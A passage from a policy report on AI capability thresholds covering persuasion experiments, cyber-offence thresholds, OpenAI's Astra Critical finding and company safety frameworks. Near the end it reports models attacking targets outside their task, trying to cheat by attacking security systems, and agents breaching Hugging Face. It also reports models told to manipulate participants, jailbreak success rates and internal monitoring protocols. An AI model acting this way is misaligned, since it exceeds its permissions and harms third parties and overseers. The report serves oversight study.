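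The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which worked 27% better than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the political issues, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

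| Persuader | Average shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row comes from a follow-up experiment in which the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. This coaching did not produce a statistically clear improvement. The debaters caught up only when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Normally the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

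The AI's advantage seems to come largely from the number of claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 under the restrictions. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong.

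Another experiment tested whether AI could change behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

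Under OpenAI's 2023 levels, these results would put the models clearly above Medium, which compares them with a randomly chosen person, but far below Critical, which requires convincing "almost anyone" to act against their natural interest. After talking to an AI, 48% of the people who initially opposed the position they discussed supported it, which is impressive but not almost everyone, and giving away part of a £1 bonus barely goes against a person's interest. The experiments can't show whether the models reached High, because they included no country-wide change agent for comparison.

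### Tests of manipulation

Those experiments measured persuasion in general. Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as convincing someone to favour a risky investment. In one condition, they told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they did not ask for manipulation and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

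After the conversation, participants could act on their opinions, for example by signing a petition or staking a bonus on their investment plan. The organisations, funds and health supplements in the studies were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

| Subject | Effects of AI compared with the cards |
|---|---|
| Finance | Stronger and reversed opinions, and more people staking their bonus |
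| Public policy | Stronger and reversed opinions, and more people willing to sign a petition, but no clear effect on donations |
| Health | More reversed opinions when the model had instructions to manipulate, but no clear effect on behaviour |

In the public policy studies, an AI judge looked for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found them in 30.3% of the model's responses when researchers told the model to manipulate people and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet this instruction did not make the model significantly better at changing opinions or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less success, but this does not show that they caused it.

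A developer cannot estimate how effective a model is by counting its manipulative techniques. It also cannot treat every change of opinion as manipulation, because some participants may have responded to good arguments. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy". A threshold based on this measure alone could penalise a model for explaining things well.

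Results from one country or subject may not apply to another. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The cards also worked unusually well in the health studies, which may partly explain why the AI appeared weaker there.

### From a changed opinion to severe harm

Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to a million people and moves their opinions by an average of 3 points out of 100, and 40% of the effect lasts for a month. The lasting shift averages 1.2 points, but this doesn't show how many people changed their minds. It could mean that 12,000 people did, or 1.2% of the million, or that everyone agreed a little more strongly with what they already believed.

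To estimate how many people change sides, analysts need to know how many were close to the middle. If everyone moves by the same amount, the calculation is:

people who change sides = people reached × share of them at each point near the middle × lasting shift in points

If opinions are spread evenly across the scale, each point contains 1% of people, and 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1.2 = 12,000 people would change sides. On a polarised issue, each point near the middle might contain only 0.2% of people, and 2,400 would change sides. If many people were undecided and each point near the middle contained 3%, the number would be 36,000.

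Timing also matters, because only part of the effect lasts. The next table assumes that opinions are spread evenly and that everyone votes for one of two candidates. Each person who switches moves a vote from one candidate to the other, which changes the margin by two. The figures for how much of the effect lasts are based on the two political persuasion studies.

| Time between conversation and vote | Effect remaining | People who change sides | Change in the margin |
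|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30,000 | 60,000 votes |
| One month | About 40% | 12,000 | 24,000 votes |
| Ten months | About 14% | 4,200 | 8,400 votes |

A 24,000-vote change in the margin would reverse a result decided by 10,000 votes but not one decided by 50,000. If the million people were spread evenly over 100 districts, the margin in each would change by only 240 votes. An opposing campaign with its own chatbot might win back three-quarters of the 12,000, leaving 3,000. The first campaign would also have to persuade a million people to have the conversation. The political conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid.

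The severity of the harm also depends on what people are persuaded to do. If 12,000 people each put $5,000 into a fraudulent fund, they lose $60 million. If they refuse a vaccine and the disease then kills one in a thousand of them, 12 people die. Neither outcome meets even the lower figures in OpenAI's 2026 framework. Changing the government of a large country could have much greater consequences, but people would disagree about whether they were good or bad.

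### A threshold or rules on use

Scale is one of the better arguments for a threshold. A million 14-minute conversations take about 233,000 hours. At £12 an hour, the rate the 2026 study paid its randomly recruited persuaders, they would cost a campaign £2.8 million, and those persuaders were much less effective than the AI. A large political party could already afford that, but a small extremist group probably could not. With an AI, neither would need to recruit and manage the staff.

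Manipulation can be slow to detect, which is another reason to test models before release. A cyberattack usually leaves a damaged system to find, but a gradual change in public opinion may have many causes, and the people affected may not notice anything wrong. OpenAI can monitor how people use its own products, but not what they do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Personal tailoring is a weaker reason for testing because it produced only small gains in the 2025 experiments. Akbulut and colleagues note that other researchers have found larger effects, so the question is still open.

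The case for rules on use is that the same ability can be helpful or harmful. A model that can explain evidence quickly and clearly might talk someone out of a conspiracy theory or into one. Limiting how many facts a model can supply would make it less persuasive but also less useful. A rule against running thousands of fake accounts targets the misuse more directly. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that, for mass persuasion, how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

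Open-weight models weaken both approaches. Their users can ignore a company's rules, and a threshold for the most advanced models would not stop someone from adapting a small one. Defences that don't depend on the model, such as checks for fake accounts and delays on unusual bank transfers, would still work. Labelling AI messages seems less promising, because research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labels did not make the messages less persuasive.

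On current evidence, rules on use and social defences should be the main safeguards, because a limit on persuasion scores would restrict a useful ability, and the scores have no known connection to severe harm. Developers should still test models for persuasion before release. The experiments show that they can measure it, and publishing the results would give election officials and banks some warning. OpenAI prefers monitoring after release, which provides this warning only once people are already using the model.

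### Measurements that could support a limit

Financial fraud is the easiest place to start, because the harm is in money. Suppose 10 million people could encounter a fraudulent investment chatbot, each person who falls for it would lose $5,000, and a regulator will tolerate at most $1 billion in total losses. Then:

permitted rise in bad decisions = $1 billion ÷ (10 million × $5,000) = 2%

The model would reach the capability threshold if it led 2 more people in every 100 to choose the bad investment. Under the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, no model could reach the threshold in this scenario. Even if all 10 million people fell for the fraud, they would lose $50 billion, and the definition requires hundreds of billions.

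If 10% of people would choose the bad investment anyway, a trial with two groups of about 3,800 participants each would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. That is fewer people in total than Akbulut and colleagues recruited for their nine studies. The trial could use small bonuses and repay participants for any losses.

To measure the effect of manipulation separately, researchers could have another group talk to a model that used only accurate claims and fair arguments. If this model changed as many decisions as the manipulative one, a limit on manipulative techniques would do little to reduce the losses. Researchers could also have other groups talk to the manipulative model repeatedly over several weeks, or hear a warning from their bank before deciding. They would need to run the trial in several countries and check whether the effect lasted until people would normally transfer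 the money.

Banks, police and online platforms would have to supply the number of people a fraudster could reach, and a developer would need to update it as fraudsters and defences changed. How much loss to tolerate would remain a political choice. An election threshold would be much harder to set, because a government would have to decide how many votes a chatbot is allowed to change, and it stands to gain or lose from the answer.

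## Cyber-offence

A hacking test has a clearer result than a persuasion test, because the model either breaks into the system or fails to. Criminals and governments also carry out cyberattacks every day, so analysts have real examples to work from. Even so, AI developers set quite different danger thresholds for hacking.

### Four companies, four lines

Most of the thresholds concern vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker into a system, and exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. A hardened target is a system whose owner has made it difficult to attack.

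*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares companies' published cyber thresholds. The table takes Amazon's wording from that comparison and the other companies' wording from their own frameworks.

| Threshold | Attacker | Target | What the model does by itself | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not specified | "Reasonably hardened" systems, or flaws that matter in real operations | Automates whole attacks, or automates finding and exploiting flaws | The bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks |
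| OpenAI, Critical | Not specified; may supply only a goal | Many hardened, real-world critical systems | Finds and exploits zero-days without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | None in the wording |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Not specified | Not specified, but the attacks must be high-impact and add severe expected harm | Nothing; helping a person is enough | No generative AI |
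| Amazon, Critical | Moderately skilled, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | New, high-value vulnerabilities | Automates writing and using the exploits | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | | | |

Suppose a model lets a computing student find new flaws in a popular email program and automatically writes working exploits for them, but the student still has to plan the attack. The model exceeds Amazon's threshold and probably OpenAI's High threshold, but not OpenAI's Critical threshold. Whether it exceeds Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much damage analysts expect. If another company then publishes an equally capable open-weight model, the first model no longer exceeds Amazon's threshold, because it no longer adds anything to what is publicly available. Its status under Google DeepMind's threshold does not change,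 because that baseline excludes all generative AI.

A different model might make a team of expert hackers five times faster without automating any part of their work. Such a model could cross Google DeepMind's threshold, but it would cross neither of OpenAI's, and Amazon's threshold is about people with less skill. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work.

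OpenAI's later *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High more loosely, as models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The second criterion covers the expert team, which the framework's wording leaves out. The first is close to the definition of Critical, which differs mainly in requiring a model to succeed against many systems and without human help.

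OpenAI also describes its cyber capability thresholds in nearly the same words in two documents that define severe harm very differently. The top two cyber tiers in its governance framework for California and the EU closely follow the High and Critical tiers in its Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI counts $1 billion in losses from a single incident as severe in the governance framework, compared with hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI had derived its capability thresholds from the harm it wanted to prevent, a harm limit at least a hundred times stricter should have led to lower thresholds. The similar wording suggests that it started from recognisable hacking skills instead.

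A few companies have put numbers in their cyber thresholds. According to Jackson and colleagues, the coding company Magic would act if its model made it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover zero-days or break critical infrastructure. One of Meta's scenarios involves vulnerabilities that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI proposed that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing important hacking tasks. It later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. Doubling productivity is easier to test than "removing bottlenecks", since researchers can time people with and without the model.

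### Easier to test than to limit

In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of text inside a vulnerable system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text. A computer can mark the result, and the testers can repeat the exercise hundreds of times on an isolated network without recruiting volunteers. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

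Cyber-offence, unlike autonomous replication, has evidence from real attacks. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used an AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. These cases make the threat model much more credible, although they do not show how much damage the attackers would have done without AI.

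The difficulty is that defenders need the same skill. A security team has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a model that is good at finding flaws is useful to both sides. How dangerous it is depends partly on who gets it first. Suppose a model can find 100 serious flaws in common software. If attackers and defenders receive it on the same day, attackers can use all 100 until the patches arrive. If defenders receive it a month earlier, find 80 of the flaws and patch 90% of the affected machines, they remove 72% of the attackers' opportunities (0.8 × 0.9). The model's test score is the same in both cases. (These figures are invented.)

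For a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, Google DeepMind recommends securing the weights at a level designed mainly to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It accepts that well-resourced governments might also want to steal the model, but argues that automated defences might limit the damage after a theft and that stricter security would slow innovation. This is reasonable if defenders can patch quickly, but much less so for old industrial equipment, which its owners may be unable to update for years.

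Patching also makes tests and thresholds go out of date. Many tests use vulnerabilities that researchers have already made public, and a model may have seen the solutions during training. A threshold that refers to "hardened" systems becomes harder to reach, because owners will fix the flaws that today's models find. A model that can break into most hardened systems this year might fail against later ones, and so fall below the threshold without losing any ability.

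Damage is the hardest part to measure. The FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and similar impersonation in 2024, with reported losses of over $70 million, according to figures cited by Jackson and colleagues. That is only about $360 per complaint, and the total omits losses that victims did not report. Security companies publish much larger estimates of the threat, but may overstate it to sell their products. An industry group counted about four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020, but the count does not show how much of the increase AI caused.

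Records of small crimes are also a poor guide to very large ones. Even the NotPetya attack did less than a tenth of the damage that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls severe. To estimate the chance of an attack that severe, analysts have to extrapolate well beyond the costliest known cases.

### The UK's 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute uses a 32-step simulation to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. As with autonomous replication, a model that is good at each step can still fail to finish. The next table assumes that all the steps are equally hard and that the model gets one try at each.

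| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

These are calculations, not the institute's results, and a real model can often retry a failed step. They show why a developer should not wait for a completed attack before acting. A model whose success rate at each step rises from 90% to 98% goes from almost never finishing the attack to finishing about half the time. The average number of steps completed rises more gradually, from about 9 to 23, so it makes a better alert threshold.

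The institute also estimated, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), that METR's 80% time horizon, a stricter standard than the 50% horizon, was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate the horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year, too fast for an annual review of cyber thresholds.

Later models performed above the trend on the institute's own cyber tasks. A few such results could mean that progress has sped up, or that one generation of models made an unusually large jump. A developer choosing a buffer should assume the faster rate until more results arrive, because an unnecessary round of testing does far less harm than failing to notice that a model has crossed the threshold.

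### A Bayesian network for cyber risk

Jackson and colleagues, of the University of California, Berkeley, propose calculating the risk from an AI model with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the variables it influences. They think a pass mark on a test is the wrong kind of threshold because it divides models into safe and dangerous and leaves out attackers and defences.

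Analysts start with a threshold described in words. The white paper's example, adapted from earlier work by Raman and colleagues, is a model that changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, or that shifts the threat rapidly or dramatically. The analysts break the threshold down into variables, such as how well the model writes or how easily criminals can obtain it. They give each variable a few possible states and estimate the probability of each state given the variables that influence it.

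The estimates can combine test results, crime records and expert opinion. For example, if an expert thinks that a certain kind of attack works 20% of the time, analysts might count that opinion as two successes in ten attempts. If researchers then record 16 successes in 40 real attempts, the combined estimate is 18 out of 50, or 36%. The expert's opinion has less effect on the estimate as more data arrive.

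When a new test result comes in, the network updates every connected probability. The last variable might be the overall risk, with states running from "low" to "intolerable". A company could decide in advance to add safeguards or withhold a model once the probability of "intolerable" passes a stated figure.

The white paper's worked example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to get someone to open a harmful link or hand over a password. The attacker's variables include how realistic the messages are, how well they fit the target, how much of the work is automated and how many messages are sent. The defender's variables are email filters, staff training and response speed. In the illustrative network, variables such as the AI's mastery of language and the quality of the filter determine the chance that an employee opens a malicious email.

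Jackson and colleagues do not calculate whether any model crosses the threshold, but some of the research they cite can show how the calculation would work. In one experiment, people clicked on 54% of phishing messages from an automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts, and on 12% of ordinary ones. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model writes as well as an expert. Suppose also that an employer's filter stops half of expert-level messages and 80% of ordinary ones. Then the chance that a message gets a click is:

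0.3 × 0.5 × 54% + 0.7 × 0.2 × 12% ≈ 9.8%

The model then passes a writing test that 90% of expert-level models pass and only 20% of weaker ones do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it writes at an expert level rises to:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

| What the analysts know | Chance that the model writes like an expert | Chance that a message gets a click |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the first estimate | 30% | 9.8% |
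| The model passed the test | 66% | 18.6% |
| It passed, and the filter stops 97.25% of all phishing | 66% | 1.1% |

The last row uses the detection rate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved in the same line of research. If the company had set its limit at 15%, passing the test would put the model over it, and a better filter would bring the model back under. Changing one input at a time shows that the filter matters most here, and the AI developer does not control it.

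The method has serious limits, many of which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A network with simple success-or-failure variables misses partial successes. Its structure has to be updated regularly as attackers change their methods. There is no standard way to turn a test score into a probability, and there are no records of intolerable AI harm to check the answer against. Someone would still have to choose the 15%, and Jackson and colleagues regard that choice as a question for society.

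Data on phishing are plentiful, but the companies' thresholds mostly concern zero-days and attacks on hardened systems, for which data are scarce. A network that modelled these would depend far more on expert opinion, so its output would deserve less confidence than a calculation based on thousands of emails.

### How OpenAI moved from High to Critical

In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached its High threshold for cybersecurity, so the model needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. By August, OpenAI was testing a more capable model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

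The stakes were much higher than in February because a Critical rating, unlike a High one, requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What it held back | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules | Astra work that met them |
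| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads | Smaller-scale training and tests |
| 28 August | No new finding | Some small experimental runs | The large training run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Wide access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | Preparations to release Astra |

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. But it says this pause was a response to the July attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. The threshold therefore explains only part of the slowdown.

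OpenAI based its finding of 1 September on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it discovered during the test.

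Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found new flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that let the attacker run commands on a computer once somebody opened a web file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

These results are impressive, but they don't quite match the definition of Critical, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems. The announcement describes one browser and one operating system in detail. OpenAI may have had evidence that it did not include. If not, it made a cautious judgement from a few striking examples, which is the right way to err with a threshold this serious. The online critique called the Critical threshold "extremely high" in 2025, but a model reached it less than 17 months after OpenAI published it.

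### What OpenAI specified and released

The safeguards for Astra address misuse by attackers and harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. The second danger can arise inside the company, so it matters before release as well as after.

For its own research, OpenAI required stronger isolation of any system that runs model-written code. It designed its networks so that one break-in alone would not give access to the internet. Automatic monitors check the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough systems. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

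The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a serious breach and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. A model could therefore keep going for up to an hour after detection. That is far shorter than the week OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, but an hour is a long time for a model that works much faster than a person.

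OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more often. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if an attacker made ten independent attempts, the chance that Astra would accept at least one is 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. The published refusal rate covers only the model's own refusals. An attacker would also have to get past separate filters, which stop some requests that the model accepts, and OpenAI can close accounts that keep trying.

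On 3 September OpenAI began to release Astra. As a compromise between withholding the model and releasing everything, it first gave a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, with a programme for defenders to follow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in August that it was not a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few" (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model*, 2026).

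Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Defenders may also lose time, because their requests look much like an attacker's.

### Whether the threshold did its work

OpenAI argues that the threshold made it act early. The company announced its concern within a day of reaching the threshold, before it had proof, and delayed parts of a valuable product. It then concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Without a published threshold, OpenAI could have done less, and outsiders would not have known what to ask.

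However, the halt never fully happened. From 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but it let work on the model continue wherever the new security rules were in place. It restarted its largest training run four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It announced that finding together with its conclusion that the safeguards were good enough, so it never described the model as Critical and its safeguards as inadequate at the same time.

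OpenAI can reply that it followed the text. The framework requires a halt only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and it had begun to do so on 7 August. This is a fair reading, but it makes the requirement weak, because a company can specify a safeguard by writing it down, which is much easier than showing that it works. The framework also has no standard for Critical that outsiders could use to check the list of safeguards. According to the critique from 2025, it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice even for High, and OpenAI's posts on Astra list many measures but give no pass mark for them.

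A more serious criticism is that the threshold missed the most important incident of the summer. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the breach to another unreleased model. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. If so, a less capable model with weak safeguards did more harm than a more capable one with strong safeguards, and a threshold based only on capability would wrongly rank the more capable model as more dangerous.

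The evidence on whether Astra stays within its instructions is also mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. But *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) describes results that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 28 September. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

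The two results are compatible. The institute counted completed attacks, so Astra's higher figure may partly reflect greater skill rather than a stronger inclination to break the rules. The filters were also off during the institute's test, but would be on for the public. Still, the institute's result shows that OpenAI's test did not cover every way the model might exceed its instructions. That result came out almost four weeks after OpenAI had judged the safeguards sufficient.

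The threshold worked as a warning and as a reason to restrict access, but it worked poorly as a limit on development. Its main flaw was that OpenAI put off defining the Critical safeguards until a model reached that level. Stelling and colleagues had found the same practice across the industry. OpenAI had nearly seven months between treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High and finding that Astra was Critical. If it had published the Critical standard by the time it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, along with the tests the safeguards would have to pass, outsiders could have judged in August whether Astra's development should continue.

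## Who sets the thresholds and how they are changed

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, decided that Astra met it, and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. By then it was planning to revise the framework it had used to make those decisions. The framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree at any point.

AI companies still mostly set capability thresholds on their own. METR found such thresholds in nine companies' safety policies in 2025, and each policy was the company's own. A developer writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and can amend the text afterwards. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone.

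### Checks inside and outside the companies

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind each threshold and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Until the board is involved, everyone taking part is a leader of the company that wants to release the model.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and it shows many of its staff its unredacted Risk Reports. Each year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer can confirm that Anthropic published a report on time, but not that it set a threshold at the right level.

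Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that outsiders are guaranteed a review of a report's reasoning only in rare cases. The model must be able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security, and Anthropic must judge that it has significantly redacted the public version of the report. In February 2026 Anthropic said that none of its models yet required such a review, although it was running pilots.

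OpenAI expanded outside assessors' access on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can receive source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

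Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, on fairly good terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

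The four assignments concern alignment, monitoring and the inner workings of models. None involves examining whether OpenAI's capability thresholds are set at the right level.

### How an outside assessment scored the frameworks

The most detailed outside check on the thresholds themselves is the assessment that Stelling and colleagues, of SaferAI, published in December 2025. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria and gave quotations and reasons for every score. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

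They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best existing practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The criteria come from SaferAI's own risk management framework, so a low score partly measures distance from one organisation's ideal. The last column is harder to dismiss, because at least one company has already made each of those commitments.

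The gap is widest in governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. A company could copy these arrangements from a bank. Copying would help less with risk analysis, which thresholds depend on, because even the best existing practices combined score only 39%.

Besides the vague risk tolerances, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies had almost no process for discovering dangers outside their predefined categories, and a company can't set a threshold for a danger it never looks for. It was also often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. They concluded that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

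### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic earned its top score for a policy that it soon replaced, on 24 February 2026. Since 2023, the company had promised to pause if a model was about to reach a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. The new policy, version 3.0, drops that promise and separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Anthropic's own commitment | Recommendation to the industry |
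|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Keep at least the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that the model does not make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Automated AI research | Pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap | A strong argument that risks are under control |
| Security of the weights | Keep ASL-3 security | At some thresholds, protection against theft by governments |

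Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" the recommendations. Williams and Freund read the policy as committing Anthropic to the stronger measures only if other companies adopt them or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Holden Karnofsky, whose primer had made the case for if-then commitments, led the revision. He says its biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause.

One of Anthropic's reasons was that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

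The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead, it added safeguards as a precaution without being able to say whether the model needed them, which was weak evidence for persuading others. Governments also moved slowly, and US policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Another reason was that, although Anthropic could afford the ASL-3 safeguards, some of the later ones might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes its strictest security level as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argues that if it paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. And the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached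 a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly measures.

These reasons support different changes. Ambiguity is a good reason to stop expecting thresholds to persuade other people, but it doesn't justify dropping the pause, because the old policy already required Anthropic to assume in ambiguous cases that the model had crossed the threshold. The case for dropping the pause rests on competition and on Anthropic's belief that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers. Outsiders can't easily test that belief, and any company in a race would like to believe the same about itself.

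Williams and Freund, who write for themselves and not for GovAI, first reacted negatively to the new policy and then became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and an escape clause in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Keeping the promise to pause and then using the clause would have encouraged the company to argue that each model added little risk, even when it added a lot. They think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints, and they value the Risk Reports, which cover some models used only internally and explain the company's decisions to proceed.

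They also set out much of the critics' case. A pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have damaged its reputation. A report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the promise was binding. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. And if the problem is collective, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

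The most troubling change in Version 3.0, which got less attention than the pause, was the removal of the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. That same month, Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold. If a model had reached it, the company would have had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The only remaining threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which is roughly equivalent to the higher of the two old thresholds.

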